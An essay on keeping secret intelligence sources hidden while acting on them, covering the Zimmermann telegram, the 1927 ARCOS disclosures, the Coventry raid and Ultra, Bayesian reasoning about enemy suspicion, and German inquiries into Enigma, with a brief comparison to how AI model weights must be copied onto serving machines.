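# Using a secret advantage without revealing it: from the Coventry myth to serving AI models

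## How using a secret can give it away

In intelligence work, a source is a means of getting secret information, such as a broken cipher or an agent in a foreign ministry. A source is useful only when somebody acts on its information, and the opponent can often see the action, such as a convoy changing course or a government breaking off relations. He may then ask how anyone knew enough to do it. If he finds the answer, or suspects it strongly enough to change his ciphers, intelligence officers call the source compromised. They usually protect a source with cover, which is a believable alternative explanation for the action. British codebreakers faced this problem twice in ten years, in 1917 and 1927, with very different results.

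### The Zimmermann telegram, 1917

On the first day of the First World War, Britain cut Germany's transatlantic telegraph cable. German messages to the Americas then had to go through neutral countries or over cables that crossed enemy territory, where the British could copy them. The copies went to Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking office.

On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram for his envoy in Mexico. Germany was about to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which might well bring the United States into the war. If that happened, Zimmermann was offering Mexico an alliance, money, and the return of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Officials in Berlin gave the coded text to the American ambassador, who forwarded it through Copenhagen to the State Department. The State Department delivered it, unread, to the German embassy in Washington.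 Berlin had used a fairly new code, 0075, which the mission in Mexico did not have, so the Washington embassy put the message into an older one, 13040, and sent it on by commercial telegraph on 19 January.

Room 40 read enough of the first version to see its value. But if Berlin learned of the interception and changed its codes, Britain would be unable to read later messages, as the Foreign Office Historians' *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017) explains. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes two further difficulties. The British were also reading American cables and did not want Washington to know, and the gaps in their text might make the Americans doubt it.

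Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, solved all of these problems by getting a second copy of the message. Through a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office, he obtained the version that had arrived from Washington in code 13040. British codebreakers had already recovered most of that code and could now fill the gaps. They were also prepared to "sacrifice" it, in the words of the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*. The Mexican copy bore the date and heading that the Washington embassy had given it, so a German who compared the published text with his own files would look for the leak on the American side of the Atlantic.

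Britain held the telegram for more than two weeks, hoping that the submarine campaign alone would bring the United States into the war. On 22 February the British gave the text to the American ambassador in London, Walter Page. Page passed on their conditions in a cable to Washington, which the US State Department later printed. The British wanted their method kept "profoundly secret", but "they put no prohibition on the publication of Zimmermann's telegram itself". Page added that the copies had been "bought in Mexico", which was true but incomplete.

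The Americans then created their own cover story for how they had got the telegram. They obtained the German ambassador's coded message to Mexico from Western Union's Washington office, and an official at their London embassy deciphered it with keys from Room 40. President Wilson could now say truthfully that his own people had obtained and deciphered the telegram. The Associated Press carried the story on 1 March. Some readers thought the telegram was Allied propaganda until Zimmermann acknowledged that he had written it. The United States declared war on Germany on 6 April.

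The best evidence that the cover worked is the report of an official German inquiry, dated 4 April 1917, which *The Zimmermann Telegram* prints in translation. The investigators considered that the Americans might have known code 0075 or code 13040, or that a traitor had given them the text. They argued against 0075 because anyone reading that code would have had the version of 16 January, and the newspapers had printed the date as 19 January. They doubted that anybody had worked out 13040 because the published text was complete, even in a name like Arizona, which took four code groups. The date and the complete text both came from Hall's Mexican copy. The investigators decided that treason was more probable and asked which clerks had been alone in the Washington chancery. They even took the American secretary of state's remark that an explanation would endanger lives as support for treason.

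This was partly luck. The investigators considered the correct explanation, including the possibility of British help, but persuaded themselves it was wrong.

### The ARCOS disclosures, 1927

After the war, Room 40 and its army counterpart merged into the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), which had 94 staff in 1924. Soviet diplomatic messages were among its main targets. According to McKay's *British SIGINT and the Bear, 1919-1941* (1997), much of the material came from the post office in Peking. British agents there supplied so many Soviet telegrams that the codebreakers could reconstruct whole tables of the numbers that Soviet clerks added to their code groups to disguise them.

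On 12 May 1927 police raided the London premises of the Soviet trade delegation and ARCOS, the All Russian Co-operative Society. They were looking for a confidential military document that the government believed Soviet agents had copied there. The police did not find it. On 24 May the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, had to account for the raid in the House of Commons, and announced that he meant to break off relations with Moscow.

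Baldwin based his case partly on papers from the building and partly on telegrams. Hansard (1927), the official record of debates, records that he read out an order of November 1926 from Moscow to its representative in Peking, and two messages that the Soviet chargé d'affaires in London had sent to Moscow that April. In one of the April messages, the chargé doubted that there would be a raid on his embassy. Partway through the other, Baldwin stopped to say that "there is one word missing". Words are often missing from partly solved or badly received cipher messages but seldom from stolen letters, so his remark suggested that the British had intercepted and deciphered the message.

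Two days later the government published telegrams in a White Paper. According to Hansard, the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, quoted another Moscow message in that day's debate. He told members he had a great mass of such information, but that it was "undesirable" to produce more. J. R. Clynes, for the Labour opposition, thought ministers were trying to justify a raid that had plainly failed.

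The government could still have hidden the source of the documents in the second part of the White Paper by attributing them to a recent Chinese police raid on the Soviet embassy in Peking. But when a member of Parliament asked whether they came from there, Chamberlain said that they did not and then, according to Hansard, refused to say where the government had got them.

Moscow changed its ciphers, and historians disagree about how much Britain lost. The usual account, in the University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* and in McKay, is that the Soviets switched to a system the British could not break. McKay identifies it as the one-time pad, a list of random numbers at least as long as the message. The clerk adds the numbers to the message and never uses them again. An interceptor can then learn only the message's length from the cipher text, because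 any message of that length could have produced the same cipher text with some list of numbers.

Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, disputes the usual account and traces its claim of a total loss to a memorandum by the former head of GC&CS. He reads the agency's files as showing that the codebreakers recovered quickly, as they had after earlier public statements in 1921, and went on reading Soviet diplomatic messages in much of Asia until about 1933. They lost the London traffic mainly because Britain had expelled the trade delegation and had little left there to intercept.

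John Tiltman's memoir, *Experiences 1920-1939*, fits neither version well. Tiltman was breaking Soviet ciphers in India, chiefly on the link between Moscow and Kabul, and he recalls reading them in quantity until the summer of 1928, a year after Baldwin's speech. The one-time pads arrived that year, and from then on he and his colleagues could read hardly anything. So the damage seems to have been real but slow to reach the Asian posts, and the unbroken run to 1933 that Ferris describes is hard to reconcile with the Kabul link at least.

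The new system still had a flaw because Moscow let its clerks use each pad twice. If two messages use the same numbers, subtracting one message from the other cancels the numbers and leaves only the difference between two ordinary texts. An analyst can sometimes separate the two texts from that difference. Tiltman got little from this, but from 1943 American codebreakers attacked reused Soviet pads in an operation named Venona and exposed several spies, as Light Blue Touchpaper's *The two-time pad* (2018) recounts.

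### Source and content

The British conditions in Page's cable distinguish a secret's content from its source. The content is the information itself, such as Germany's offer of Texas to Mexico. The source is how it was obtained, in this case through Room 40 and its reconstructed codes. Hall could reveal the content to the whole world and still protect the source, because the telegram could have leaked by several routes and he had made a false one look the most likely. Baldwin also revealed content, but he read out dated messages between Moscow and its own missions word for word, and Chamberlain then ruled out the one harmless explanation on offer.

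A single message usually matters only once, but its source can keep supplying others whose importance nobody can know in advance. That is a reason for caution, but caution can also do harm. The Admiralty guarded the intelligence from Room 40's codebreakers so closely that its commanders at sea did not have it. GCHQ, Britain's present-day signals intelligence agency, believes that with this intelligence they might have turned the Battle of Jutland in 1916 into a decisive victory.

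### Three ways of losing a secret

An opponent may infer a secret source from how its holder acts. The German investigators of 1917 tried to do this by working backwards from the date and wording in the newspapers. Ships and aircraft that turn up in the right place too often can provide the same kind of clue.

People and documents may also disclose a secret. Baldwin's 1927 speech did, although he never mentioned codebreaking and left Moscow to draw the easy inference. In March of that year, the Germans obtained hundreds of Room 40's political decrypts (enemy messages it had deciphered). Within weeks, according to NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), they began urgent work on better military and diplomatic ciphers, including an improved version of the Enigma machine. Their radio and cable traffic showed no sign of this work at the time, and its effects appeared only years later. In December,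 Sir Alfred Ewing, the first head of Room 40, described its work in a lecture in Edinburgh, which an NSA text identifies as the first detailed account.

Finally, somebody may copy the secret itself, if it exists as a book or a file. Room 40 owed much of its early success to German naval codebooks that the Russians had recovered in the Baltic. The investigators of 1917 worried that a thief could have photographed code 13040 and put it back, leaving nothing missing. The code cabinet in Washington had a worn lock whose combination nobody had changed since 1902, and the embassy was almost empty in summer. Copying a codebook lets an opponent use it, which does a different kind of harm from discovering a source and shutting it down.

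### Enigma, Bletchley Park and Ultra

Enigma was the cipher machine the German armed forces used in the Second World War. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a set of wired rotors and lit a lamp showing the enciphered letter. The rotors moved with each keystroke, so the same letter could come out differently each time. Military models also had a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. Sender and receiver had to set up their machines identically, using a list of settings that normally changed every day. With ten plugboard cables and three rotors chosen from five, there were about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings. Security depended on that number because an enemy could always capture a machine.

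Polish codebreakers first broke the military Enigma in December 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. GC&CS moved that year to Bletchley Park, a country house in Buckinghamshire. Its staff grew from 125 in 1939 to almost 9,000 by January 1945, by McKay's figures. Ultra was the British and later Allied name for the intelligence that came from high-grade enemy ciphers, above all Enigma. The public first heard of it in the 1970s from F. W. Winterbotham, a former insider, according to History Today's *Beyond Bletchley*.

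Codebreakers can easily lose the ability to read a cipher they have broken. They had to find new settings for each German network, usually every day, and they relied on German habits such as stock phrases, careless choices of setting, and procedures that gave the same information twice. A German order to change the procedure or add a rotor could stop them from reading messages for months. The Germans could give such an order without proof of a break, as long as they were suspicious enough to think the change worth the trouble.

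Changing codes was considerable trouble because new ones had to reach every ship and embassy, and this gave the codebreakers some protection. The German mission in Mexico still had no copy of 0075 six months after Berlin began using that code, and this delay gave Hall his second telegram. But nobody at Bletchley Park could count on such delays. The Allies drew up written regulations for acting on Ultra. According to a popular story, Churchill left Coventry to German bombers in November 1940 to avoid losing Ultra.

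### Model weights and serving

The weights of an AI model are a newer kind of secret. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplication by very large tables of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, a long and costly process in which a computer gradually adjusts them to improve the model's results. The finished weights are stored in a file. A model with 500 billion weights, at one byte each, would take up 500 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary disk drive. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

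To write an answer, the computer repeats the arithmetic for each word or part of a word, using the weights each time, so the weights must be in the memory of the machines that do the calculation. The customer's computer does not need them, since it only sends and receives text. Engineers call the calculation inference, and running a model for users in this way is serving. A group of machines can handle only a limited number of requests at once, so a company with many customers loads copies of the weights onto many groups, often in several data centres.

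In the terms of 1917, a model's answers are the content and its weights are the source. Bletchley Park could send a general what he needed from a decrypt and keep its codebreaking at home. An AI company can also send out only the answers, but it has to put the weights on every machine that produces them, and a thief who reached one of those machines might take a working copy. Moscow disabled a British source by changing its cipher, but a rival who merely learns that a model exists cannot disable it that way. Having to copy weights to use them may give their holders a harsher version of the codebreakers' problem, or a different problem that needs different protection.

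## What was known before the Coventry raid

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers wrecked the centre of Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands. Since 1974 several writers have claimed that Winston Churchill, the prime minister, knew from Ultra that the raid was coming and let it happen to protect the source. Enough of the Air Ministry's and Bletchley Park's papers survive to check this claim almost hour by hour.

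### Three versions of the accusation

McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the claim to three books. F. W. Winterbotham wrote *The Ultra Secret* (1974), the book that made Ultra public, entirely from memory. He said that a decrypt naming Coventry openly arrived at 3 p.m. on 14 November, and that he telephoned the news to one of Churchill's private secretaries. In *Bodyguard of Lies*, Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill had two full days' notice and that the Germans referred to Coventry by a code word, "Corn". McIver dates that book to 1974, but Bowen's review of it and Strange History (2015) date it to 1975.

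William Stevenson told the most dramatic version in *A Man Called Intrepid* (1976). In his telling, a German order sent in the second week of November named Coventry openly, and Churchill had it within minutes. Churchill asked Sir William Stephenson, the intelligence chief known as Intrepid, for advice, and Stephenson told him to leave the city to burn.

These accounts cannot all be right. They disagree on whether Churchill had a few hours' warning or two days', whether he heard the news from a secretary who had taken Winterbotham's call or in conference with Intrepid, and whether the decrypt named the city or used a code word for it. According to McIver's earlier article, *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry*, Cave Brown also described RAF strikes on German air bases to counter the raid. Those strikes are hard to reconcile with the claim that the government had decided to do nothing.

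Stevenson built on the two earlier books, so the three are not independent accounts. Winterbotham did work with Ultra, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books who had taken part in wartime intelligence described him as a liaison officer who neither produced nor used the decrypts. A CIA review called his book "a prolific source of misinformation" and gave examples from other parts of the war.

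### The warnings of 9 to 13 November

German bombers found English cities at night by radio. A transmitter across the Channel sent out a narrow beam, the pilot flew along it, and other beams crossed it near the target. Most bombers used a system called Knickebein. A specialist unit, Kampfgruppe 100 (KGr. 100), had a more accurate system, X-Gerät, and went in first to start fires for the others to aim at. The X-Gerät transmitters were named after German rivers, so the British spoke of the "river" beams. The RAF's No. 80 Wing tracked and jammed the beams.

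At 14.00 GMT on Saturday 9 November, the signals officer of Fliegerkorps I, a German air corps, sent KGr. 100 its radio instructions for an operation called "Moonlight Sonata". Bletchley Park deciphered them sometime between the morning of the 10th and 5 a.m. on the 11th, according to the *Introduction* to Ghost Bombers, a website whose author went through the original files.

Ghost Bombers prints the whole decrypt, which gives frequencies, call signs and a list of numbers that aircraft could send in place of words. Number 11 meant the weather at the target, 15 to 18 meant target areas 1 to 4, and 62 meant that the beams crossed over the target. Number 9 meant KORN, German for corn or grain, and the codebreakers typed "(sic)" after it. The message contained neither a date nor the name of a city. Its most useful detail was that KGr. 100 would transmit a tuning signal at 13.00 GMT on the day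 of the operation, so British listeners could expect a few hours' notice.

By the early hours of Tuesday the 12th, Bletchley Park had read another message, which told the river stations to prepare for targets 51, 52 and 53. R. V. Jones, the physicist in charge of scientific intelligence on the Air Staff, plotted the bearings and got Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry. This was less alarming than it now looks, because earlier decrypts had contained beam settings for Coventry on fourteen days since 12 October, according to Ghost Bombers, and the new message did not mention Moonlight Sonata or an unusually heavy raid.

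A prisoner also named Coventry as a target. Anti-aircraft fire had brought down a Heinkel bomber over Kent on the evening of 9 November, and its pilot, Max Probst, was the only survivor. He told his interrogators little, so they put him in a cell with an informer. Probst told the informer that every bomber in the Luftwaffe would take part in a "colossal raid" on Coventry and Birmingham between 15 and 20 November. The Air Staff's summary, in The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940*, dates his remark to the 11th. Ghost Bombers' *Misdirection* corrects this to the 12th, based on the interrogators' note, which has that date and mentions a meeting earlier that afternoon.

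The officer who reported Probst's remarks advised caution because Probst was an untried source and Squadron Leader Humphreys, the air intelligence liaison officer at Bletchley Park, had spoken that afternoon of "pretty definite information" that the target was London and the area around it. This belief rested largely on a captured map, also from Fliegerkorps I, which showed areas in the south-east numbered 1 to 4, matching the numbers of the four target areas in the decrypt.

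Accounts differ on how many target areas there were. The decrypt lists four, the Air Staff's summary three, and Churchill's biographer Gilbert (2008) five. Gilbert's five are probably the same four, because the officer who interpreted the map thought area 1 might be either central London or the coast around Harwich and Ipswich. The summary's figure of three is harder to explain.

On this evidence the Air Ministry's director of home operations drew up a counter-plan, which he called "Cold Water". It had six parts:

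- a continuous watch on German radio, with as much jamming of the beams and beacons as possible
- patrols by British bombers over the airfields of the two German air fleets involved
- a heavy attack on the airfields that KGr. 100 used
- an attack on the beam transmitters near Cherbourg
- a heavy raid on a German city
- the greatest possible concentration of night fighters and anti-aircraft guns against the raiders

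The deputy chief of the air staff, Sholto Douglas, approved the plan on the 13th. Ghost Bombers' *Wednesday 13 November* shows from the file that Bletchley Park issued an Ultra report at 01.15 that day and no other until 02.40 on the 15th, when Coventry had been burning for hours. The Week's *History detective* quotes one of the codebreakers, Keith Batey, who recalled with dismay that they "did not break any key for several days before 14 November".

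### Thursday 14 November

Times from here on are in British time, which was an hour ahead of GMT that winter. At 03.00 the Air Ministry sent out the orders for Cold Water, to take effect on a further signal. During the day the staff prepared a note for Churchill, in which they described the four areas in the south-east and said they expected the attack between the 15th and the 20th. They thought the target was "probably in the vicinity of London", but added that if further information pointed to Coventry, Birmingham or elsewhere, they hoped to get instructions out in time.

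At 14.00 British listeners picked up the tuning signal at the time and on the frequency given in the decrypt, and traced it to KGr. 100's base at Vannes in Brittany. The operation was therefore due that night, a day earlier than anyone had expected. By 15.00 the RAF knew that the river beams crossed over Coventry. At 16.15 the Air Ministry ordered Fighter, Bomber and Coastal Commands and No. 80 Wing to carry out Cold Water, according to Ghost Bombers.

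At about this time, Churchill was leaving London to spend the weekend at a country house in Oxfordshire. As the car left Downing Street, his principal private secretary, John Martin, handed him a locked box. Churchill read the message inside and told the driver to turn round. Martin remembered him saying that he would not spend a peaceful night in the country while the capital was under heavy attack. Churchill sent the Downing Street typists home before dark and two of his younger secretaries to a deep shelter. He then waited for a raid on London, much of the time on the roof of the Air Ministry, but it did not come.

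It is uncertain what Churchill read in the car. Gilbert writes that he read the staff's note soon after midday and a newer message from the head of the Secret Intelligence Service on the road. According to the site, he read the note itself in the car. John Colville, one of the secretaries Churchill sent to the shelter, recalled that Churchill read the German signals in full. Whichever account is right, he cannot have read a fresh decrypt, because Bletchley Park had none to send. The papers could have included older decrypts or news of the tuning signal.

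Colville's diary is the best evidence of what Downing Street believed, because he wrote it that day and had no accusation to answer. He recorded that a major air operation was coming and that the Air Ministry found "its exact destination" hard to determine. Martin described the drive in a letter to *The Times* in August 1976, when the accusation was new. Jones, who received the same decrypts as Winterbotham, denied that any message naming Coventry had arrived that afternoon. He remembered wondering on his way home where the raid would be.

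Jones's memory is a little surprising, because the RAF had known since mid-afternoon where the beams crossed. Either nobody told him, or he did not regard the finding as settled. Winterbotham had the right time but the wrong source. He may have remembered the 3 p.m. beam report as a decrypt.

The first bombs fell just after 19.00 and the last at about 06.00, according to Ghost Bombers' *Thursday 14/Friday 15 November*. Ten to thirteen aircraft of KGr. 100 followed the beams and started fires, which the crews behind them then bombed. The page gives 449 German aircraft over the city, compared with a British estimate of 330 at the time. The figure of 449 is probably the best, although Gilbert gives 300 and Fighter Command's official despatch, in The London Gazette (1948), gives nearly 500. The despatch records 380 people killed and 800 seriously injured, while Gilbert gives 507 and 420. The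 usual estimate today is 568 dead, but nobody established the exact number.

### Four conditions of a real dilemma

Churchill could have faced the choice in the story only if the British knew the target, could do something useful about it, were likely to expose Ultra to the Germans by doing so, and had no cover for the action that the Germans would believe.

At about 15.00 on 14 November 1940, about four hours before the raid, the British learned from the German navigation beams that Coventry was the target. They already had the city's name from a prisoner and its bearings from a beam order that looked routine, but the Air Staff had thought London was the more likely target.

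Some useful action was possible, but not much. The RAF flew 121 night-fighter sorties, which led to two brief combats. Only some of the fighters carried radar, which was meant to find bombers in the dark. Those sets picked up eleven contacts, only one of which led to a sighting, according to Fighter Command's own account in Ghost Bombers' *Defence*. Coventry's forty heavy anti-aircraft guns fired throughout the raid, and gun crews there and at other sites claimed two bombers in total.

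Cold Water had warned that if the Germans concentrated on one city, "no matter what we do, serious superficial damage will be done". Jones made the same point about the early years of the war in a paper printed in the RAF Museum's *Air Intelligence*. He wrote that he and his colleagues often felt they were reading tomorrow's newspaper today, because the forces were too weak to stop what they could foresee.

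Accusers usually have evacuation in mind. Nobody could have moved some 240,000 people out of the city in four hours, and crowds on the roads after dark would have been in danger. A quiet warning to hospitals and fire brigades was more feasible. Gilbert writes that Cold Water brought fire engines and civil defence workers into Coventry from a wide area, but the Air Staff's summary of the plan contains only air, gun and radio measures. It is therefore unclear how much warning the city's own services received.

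Extra guns and fighters would not have looked strange in Coventry, so they were unlikely to point to Ultra. The city had been raided sixteen times in the month to 2 November. Churchill had ordered stronger anti-aircraft defences there about a week before the big raid, after Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, complained that the city was poorly protected. Twelve light Bofors guns arrived on 12 November. The city also received sixteen more barrage balloons, eight of which were flying on the night of the raid.

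The boldest part of Cold Water was the attack on the transmitters near Cherbourg. In the files, a German officer there, Mayer, reported that bombs had killed three men, and concluded that an earlier attack on one of the stations must have been deliberate too. According to Ghost Bombers, he asked for 50,000 sandbags and a labour company to protect and camouflage the sites. He had correctly inferred that the British knew where the transmitters were. The British learned of the search for guards and labourers from Ultra, which was still working. This is good evidence that the Germans could watch the British act on the beams without concluding that anyone was reading Enigma.

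The condition about cover fails most clearly. Anyone in England with a suitable receiver could find a radio beam laid across the country. Ultra had helped by telling the British when to listen for the tuning signal, but the RAF could truthfully have explained any defence of Coventry by the beams alone. Fighter Command's despatch in the London Gazette stated publicly in 1948 that the direction of the beams had been "a valuable guide" to the enemy's intentions, and Ultra remained secret for another 26 years. The RAF could also plausibly have cited the prisoner Probst as its source.

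For most of the week, none of the conditions clearly held. By the time the British knew the target, they could also explain how they knew it, and they ordered the full counter-plan within about 75 minutes.

### What the British could have done better

The evidence clears Churchill of sacrificing the city, but some criticism of British intelligence remains. A reviewer in Standpoint who, like the historian Frederick Taylor, rejects the conspiracy theory still thinks that Ultra and other sources had given "reasonable warning" of the raid.

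Ghost Bombers' *Conclusions* argues that someone might have worked out that KORN meant Coventry. Bletchley Park had already recognised PAULA as Paris and LOGE as London. In June its analysts had pointed out that the Germans liked cover names that shared the target's first letter, and had used this to connect STRASSBURG with Southampton. Few if any German nouns begin with "Co", so a German looking for a cover name to match Coventry would naturally choose one beginning with "Ko". The other likely candidates were Colchester, Corby and Consett, though Consett was probably out of range.

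This reasoning is easier in hindsight. The decrypt did not list KORN among the target areas. The word headed a series of weather and bombing reports, and Jones took it to describe how a radar screen looked under jamming. Even on the night after the raid, Bletchley Park put a question mark beside the identification. Two weeks later, KGr. 100's commander signalled "Korn 8 large fires" while over Southampton, so the word may by then have meant any target.

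Peter Gray Lucas, who had worked at an RAF listening station, wrote in 1993 that a German signal on the afternoon of the raid had read "ANGRIFF KORN", or "attack Korn". He gave no reference for this claim, and said that nobody at the station understood the signal at the time.

The captured map did more harm, because it led the Air Staff to match the numbers in the Moonlight Sonata signal to the wrong set of areas and place the whole operation a hundred miles from Coventry. The numbers must have meant parts of the city, since a German crew flying over it during the raid reported bombs in target areas 1 and 3. Better sharing of intelligence might have corrected the mistake. Jones had plotted the beam settings for Coventry but wrote that he never saw the report in which Probst named the city.

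The codebreakers at Bletchley Park wanted the RAF's measurements of the beams to use as cribs, which are pieces of text that an analyst can guess in advance and use to find a day's Enigma settings. An RAF signals officer apparently refused to share them because he thought outside information would "contaminate" the decrypts. His refusal may have made it harder to break Brown, the key that the beam stations used and one of those that Bletchley Park could not read on the 13th and 14th.

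Accounts of the jamming also differ. The head of No. 80 Wing reported that his countermeasures had been "technically successful" but had probably made little difference, because the moon was so bright that crews hardly needed radio. Coventry City Council describes a night bright enough for traffic to move without lights. According to later accounts, the jamming of the X-Gerät beams failed because KGr. 100's aircraft had an automatic receiver with a narrow filter that the British did not yet know about. The pathfinders found the city, which favours the later accounts. But on such a bright night, better jamming might have made the bombing less accurate without saving Coventry.

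The defence could also have gone better in the last hours. Two Whitley bombers attacked the Cherbourg transmitters, and the river beams stopped for the rest of the night, but by then, at about 21.00, the fires were visible for miles. The times in the RAF's records show no Blenheim fighters over Coventry between 21.14 and 01.36, although others were patrolling the approaches. Gilbert, however, writes that fighters patrolled continuously over the city. According to Ghost Bombers' *Persistence*, a planned patrol over Fécamp, on the French coast, had also been cancelled, and at a conference the next day the Air Staff wanted to know why.

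### Why the story lasted

Winterbotham had the advantage of writing first, when few readers could judge his claims about Ultra. A *Time* magazine review, quoted in findingDulcinea (2011), repeated his account as fact and concluded that "Churchill's choice doomed a city". Martin's letter and an article on the raid by N. E. Evans soon corrected the account, both in 1976, but they reached far fewer people than the books. The public could not see the wartime decrypts until 1996.

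Later writers kept repeating the claim. Christopher Hitchens repeated it in *The Atlantic* and said that no defender of Churchill had ever challenged it, although defenders had done so about 25 years earlier. In 2008 Coventry's Belgrade Theatre staged Alan Pollock's play *One Night in November*, which was advertised with the question of whether the city had been "sacrificed for the greater good". The critic Michael Billington found the play "strangely short of proof", in a review that Richards (2008) quotes with approval. Marc Ambinder, who wrote The Week's rebuttal, had heard the story from people at the top of the intelligence world. *City sacrificed 'simply not true'* (Thompson, 2025) rebutted the claim again in the *Coventry Telegraph* on the raid's 85th anniversary.

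The story probably appeals to intelligence officers because it describes a problem they recognise. Churchill did worry about protecting Ultra that autumn. In the weeks before the raid he asked who was seeing the decrypts, called them a "vast congregation" and demanded that officials reduce the number. The Allies later drew up written rules for using Ultra, and other wartime cases came closer to a real sacrifice than Coventry did. Colville did not find "the thinnest shred of truth" in Winterbotham's account of Coventry, but he accepted the principle behind it. He wrote in 1981 that everyone who worked with the decrypts understood that "German suspicions must not be aroused for the sake of ephemeral advantages".

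## How an opponent works out that it is being read

An officer whose cipher the enemy has broken seldom gets proof. He sees only consequences, such as a warship waiting at a secret meeting point or a convoy that turns away just in time. Each might have another cause, so his suspicion rises and falls with events. Probability theory can show how fast his suspicion should rise and how cover slows it.

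### How suspicion grows

Bayes' rule is the standard method of revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new event multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the cipher is broken ÷ chance of the event if it is secure)

The numbers in this example are invented. A naval staff puts the chance that its cipher is broken at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. An enemy warship then intercepts one of its supply ships in mid-ocean, which the staff judges three times as likely if the cipher is broken as if it is secure. The odds become 3 to 49, or about 6%. Three such independent interceptions would multiply the original odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, raising the probability to about 36%.

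Now suppose the supply ship's crew sees a reconnaissance aircraft each time before the warship arrives. An interception is unsurprising after a sighting, whether or not the cipher is broken, so the ratio might fall to 1.1. Three interceptions then leave the belief below 3%, and it would take 41 in total to push it past one half, compared with four without the aircraft.

Cover lowers the ratio by making the event nearly as likely with a secure cipher as with a broken one. It does not have to hide the action, or even be the explanation the enemy thinks most likely. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a post-war paper of the US Communications Intelligence Board, puts reconnaissance first in its list of disguises. But small ratios still add up, which limits how long anyone can hide regular use.

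The starting belief matters as much as the events. A staff that initially put the chance that it was being read at one in 10,000 would raise it to only about 0.3% after three interceptions without cover. This calculation also requires the interceptions to be independent. If the enemy had captured one set of orders covering all three ships, the three interceptions would be little more than one piece of evidence.

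The staff need less suspicion to justify a precaution when it is easy to take or when continued reading would do great harm. If continued reading would do twenty times as much harm as the trouble of replacing the cipher, they should replace it once they believe the chance that it is being read is above 5%. A single interception without cover is enough to raise their belief that far. Easier precautions, such as new settings for the same machine, make sense at a lower level of belief.

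### The German inquiries into Enigma

The Germans investigated Enigma's security many times. According to the publisher's summary of historian Rebecca Ratcliff's book *Delusions of Intelligence*, every internal inquiry certified the ciphers as secure. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's declassified NSA article based largely on post-war interrogations and captured papers, describes much more doubt.

The Germans got their strongest evidence first. After invading Poland in 1939, they found decrypts of their own messages among Polish papers, caught a group of Polish codebreakers who said they had broken Enigma, and learned that the Warsaw bureau had paid two mathematics students unusually high salaries. German analysts then looked for a weakness in the machine's procedures and found that operators enciphered the starting position for each message twice, which could sometimes give away the settings. But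 exploiting this would have taken a special machine or a long run on punched-card equipment, and the analysts doubted that the Poles had managed it. They tightened the procedure in early 1940, raised the number of plugboard cables from six to ten, and stopped worrying.

The German navy held its own inquiry in 1941 and found no problem, according to a summary of Mulligan (1985), *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941*.

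Doubts returned in 1943. In January, U-boats searching the North Atlantic routes to Britain found no convoys for two and a half weeks, which the website Weapons and Warfare gives as a reason Karl Dönitz, the commander of the U-boat fleet, became suspicious again. In early August, the German navy noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every one of its recent meeting points at sea. That month, the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, passed on a report that the Americans were reading the orders to U-boats. The report came from an agent in the US Navy Department whom the Abwehr considered its best in Washington.

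The navy's security staff replied that the Allies could not be reading its ciphers continuously. They accepted that the Allies might have taken cipher material from a sunken U-boat, and ordered a change of settings. According to Meyer, the navy conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read its U-boat ciphers for a short period in 1943, but thought this possible only with captured or betrayed keys. In March 1944 the Allies sank a German tanker and a submarine at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean without taking the usual steps to hide their source. The navy responded by giving each U-boat its own settings.

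Later that year the navy told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study the machine's security. Within months he showed that an analyst could find the key from a crib of only 50 letters. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but they came too late to matter. Frowein's result suggests that Germany had the talent to find the weakness earlier if someone had asked the right question.

How much the Germans knew is still disputed. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, describes Germany's wartime code makers as accepting only in 1974 that the Allies had read Enigma. But Meyer argues that by 1944 the Germans were behaving as if they knew. Both accounts could be largely right. Many German officers suspected that messages were leaking but blamed lost or betrayed keys, and the senior cryptographers still believed that nobody could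 break the machine by analysis.

### Why the inquiries failed

The investigators had several rival explanations, and some were partly true. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, finds that the naval investigators blamed Allied agents and, above all, radar and other location technology. The Allies did have good radar, as well as direction finding, in which several stations take bearings on a radio transmission and plot where they cross. In August 1943, the month of the suspicious meetings at sea, the German naval communications service set up a section to study radar. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, describes U-boat commanders sending in repeated reports on Allied location devices.

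An investigator who believes that the enemy has extraordinary radar expects interceptions even if his cipher is secure, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, as it does when he sees an aircraft. The Germans' belief in such radar therefore gave the Allies extra cover.

The theory that the keys had been stolen was even harder to test. The Allies could read messages by capturing a list of settings or by successfully attacking the machine, so either could explain a suspicious sinking. If the leaks had continued through several key changes, theft would have become a less likely explanation, but the navy could always suppose that the Allies had captured or bought the new keys too.

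The investigators also started from a very low estimate of the danger. One reason, reflected in the title of Ratcliff (2003), *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, was the huge number of possible settings. A machine testing a billion settings a second would need about 5,000 years to try all 1.6 × 10²⁰. But cribs and operators' mistakes let codebreakers rule out most settings at once. German mathematicians had considered some attacks of this kind, but believed they would require about 30 messages enciphered with the same setting.

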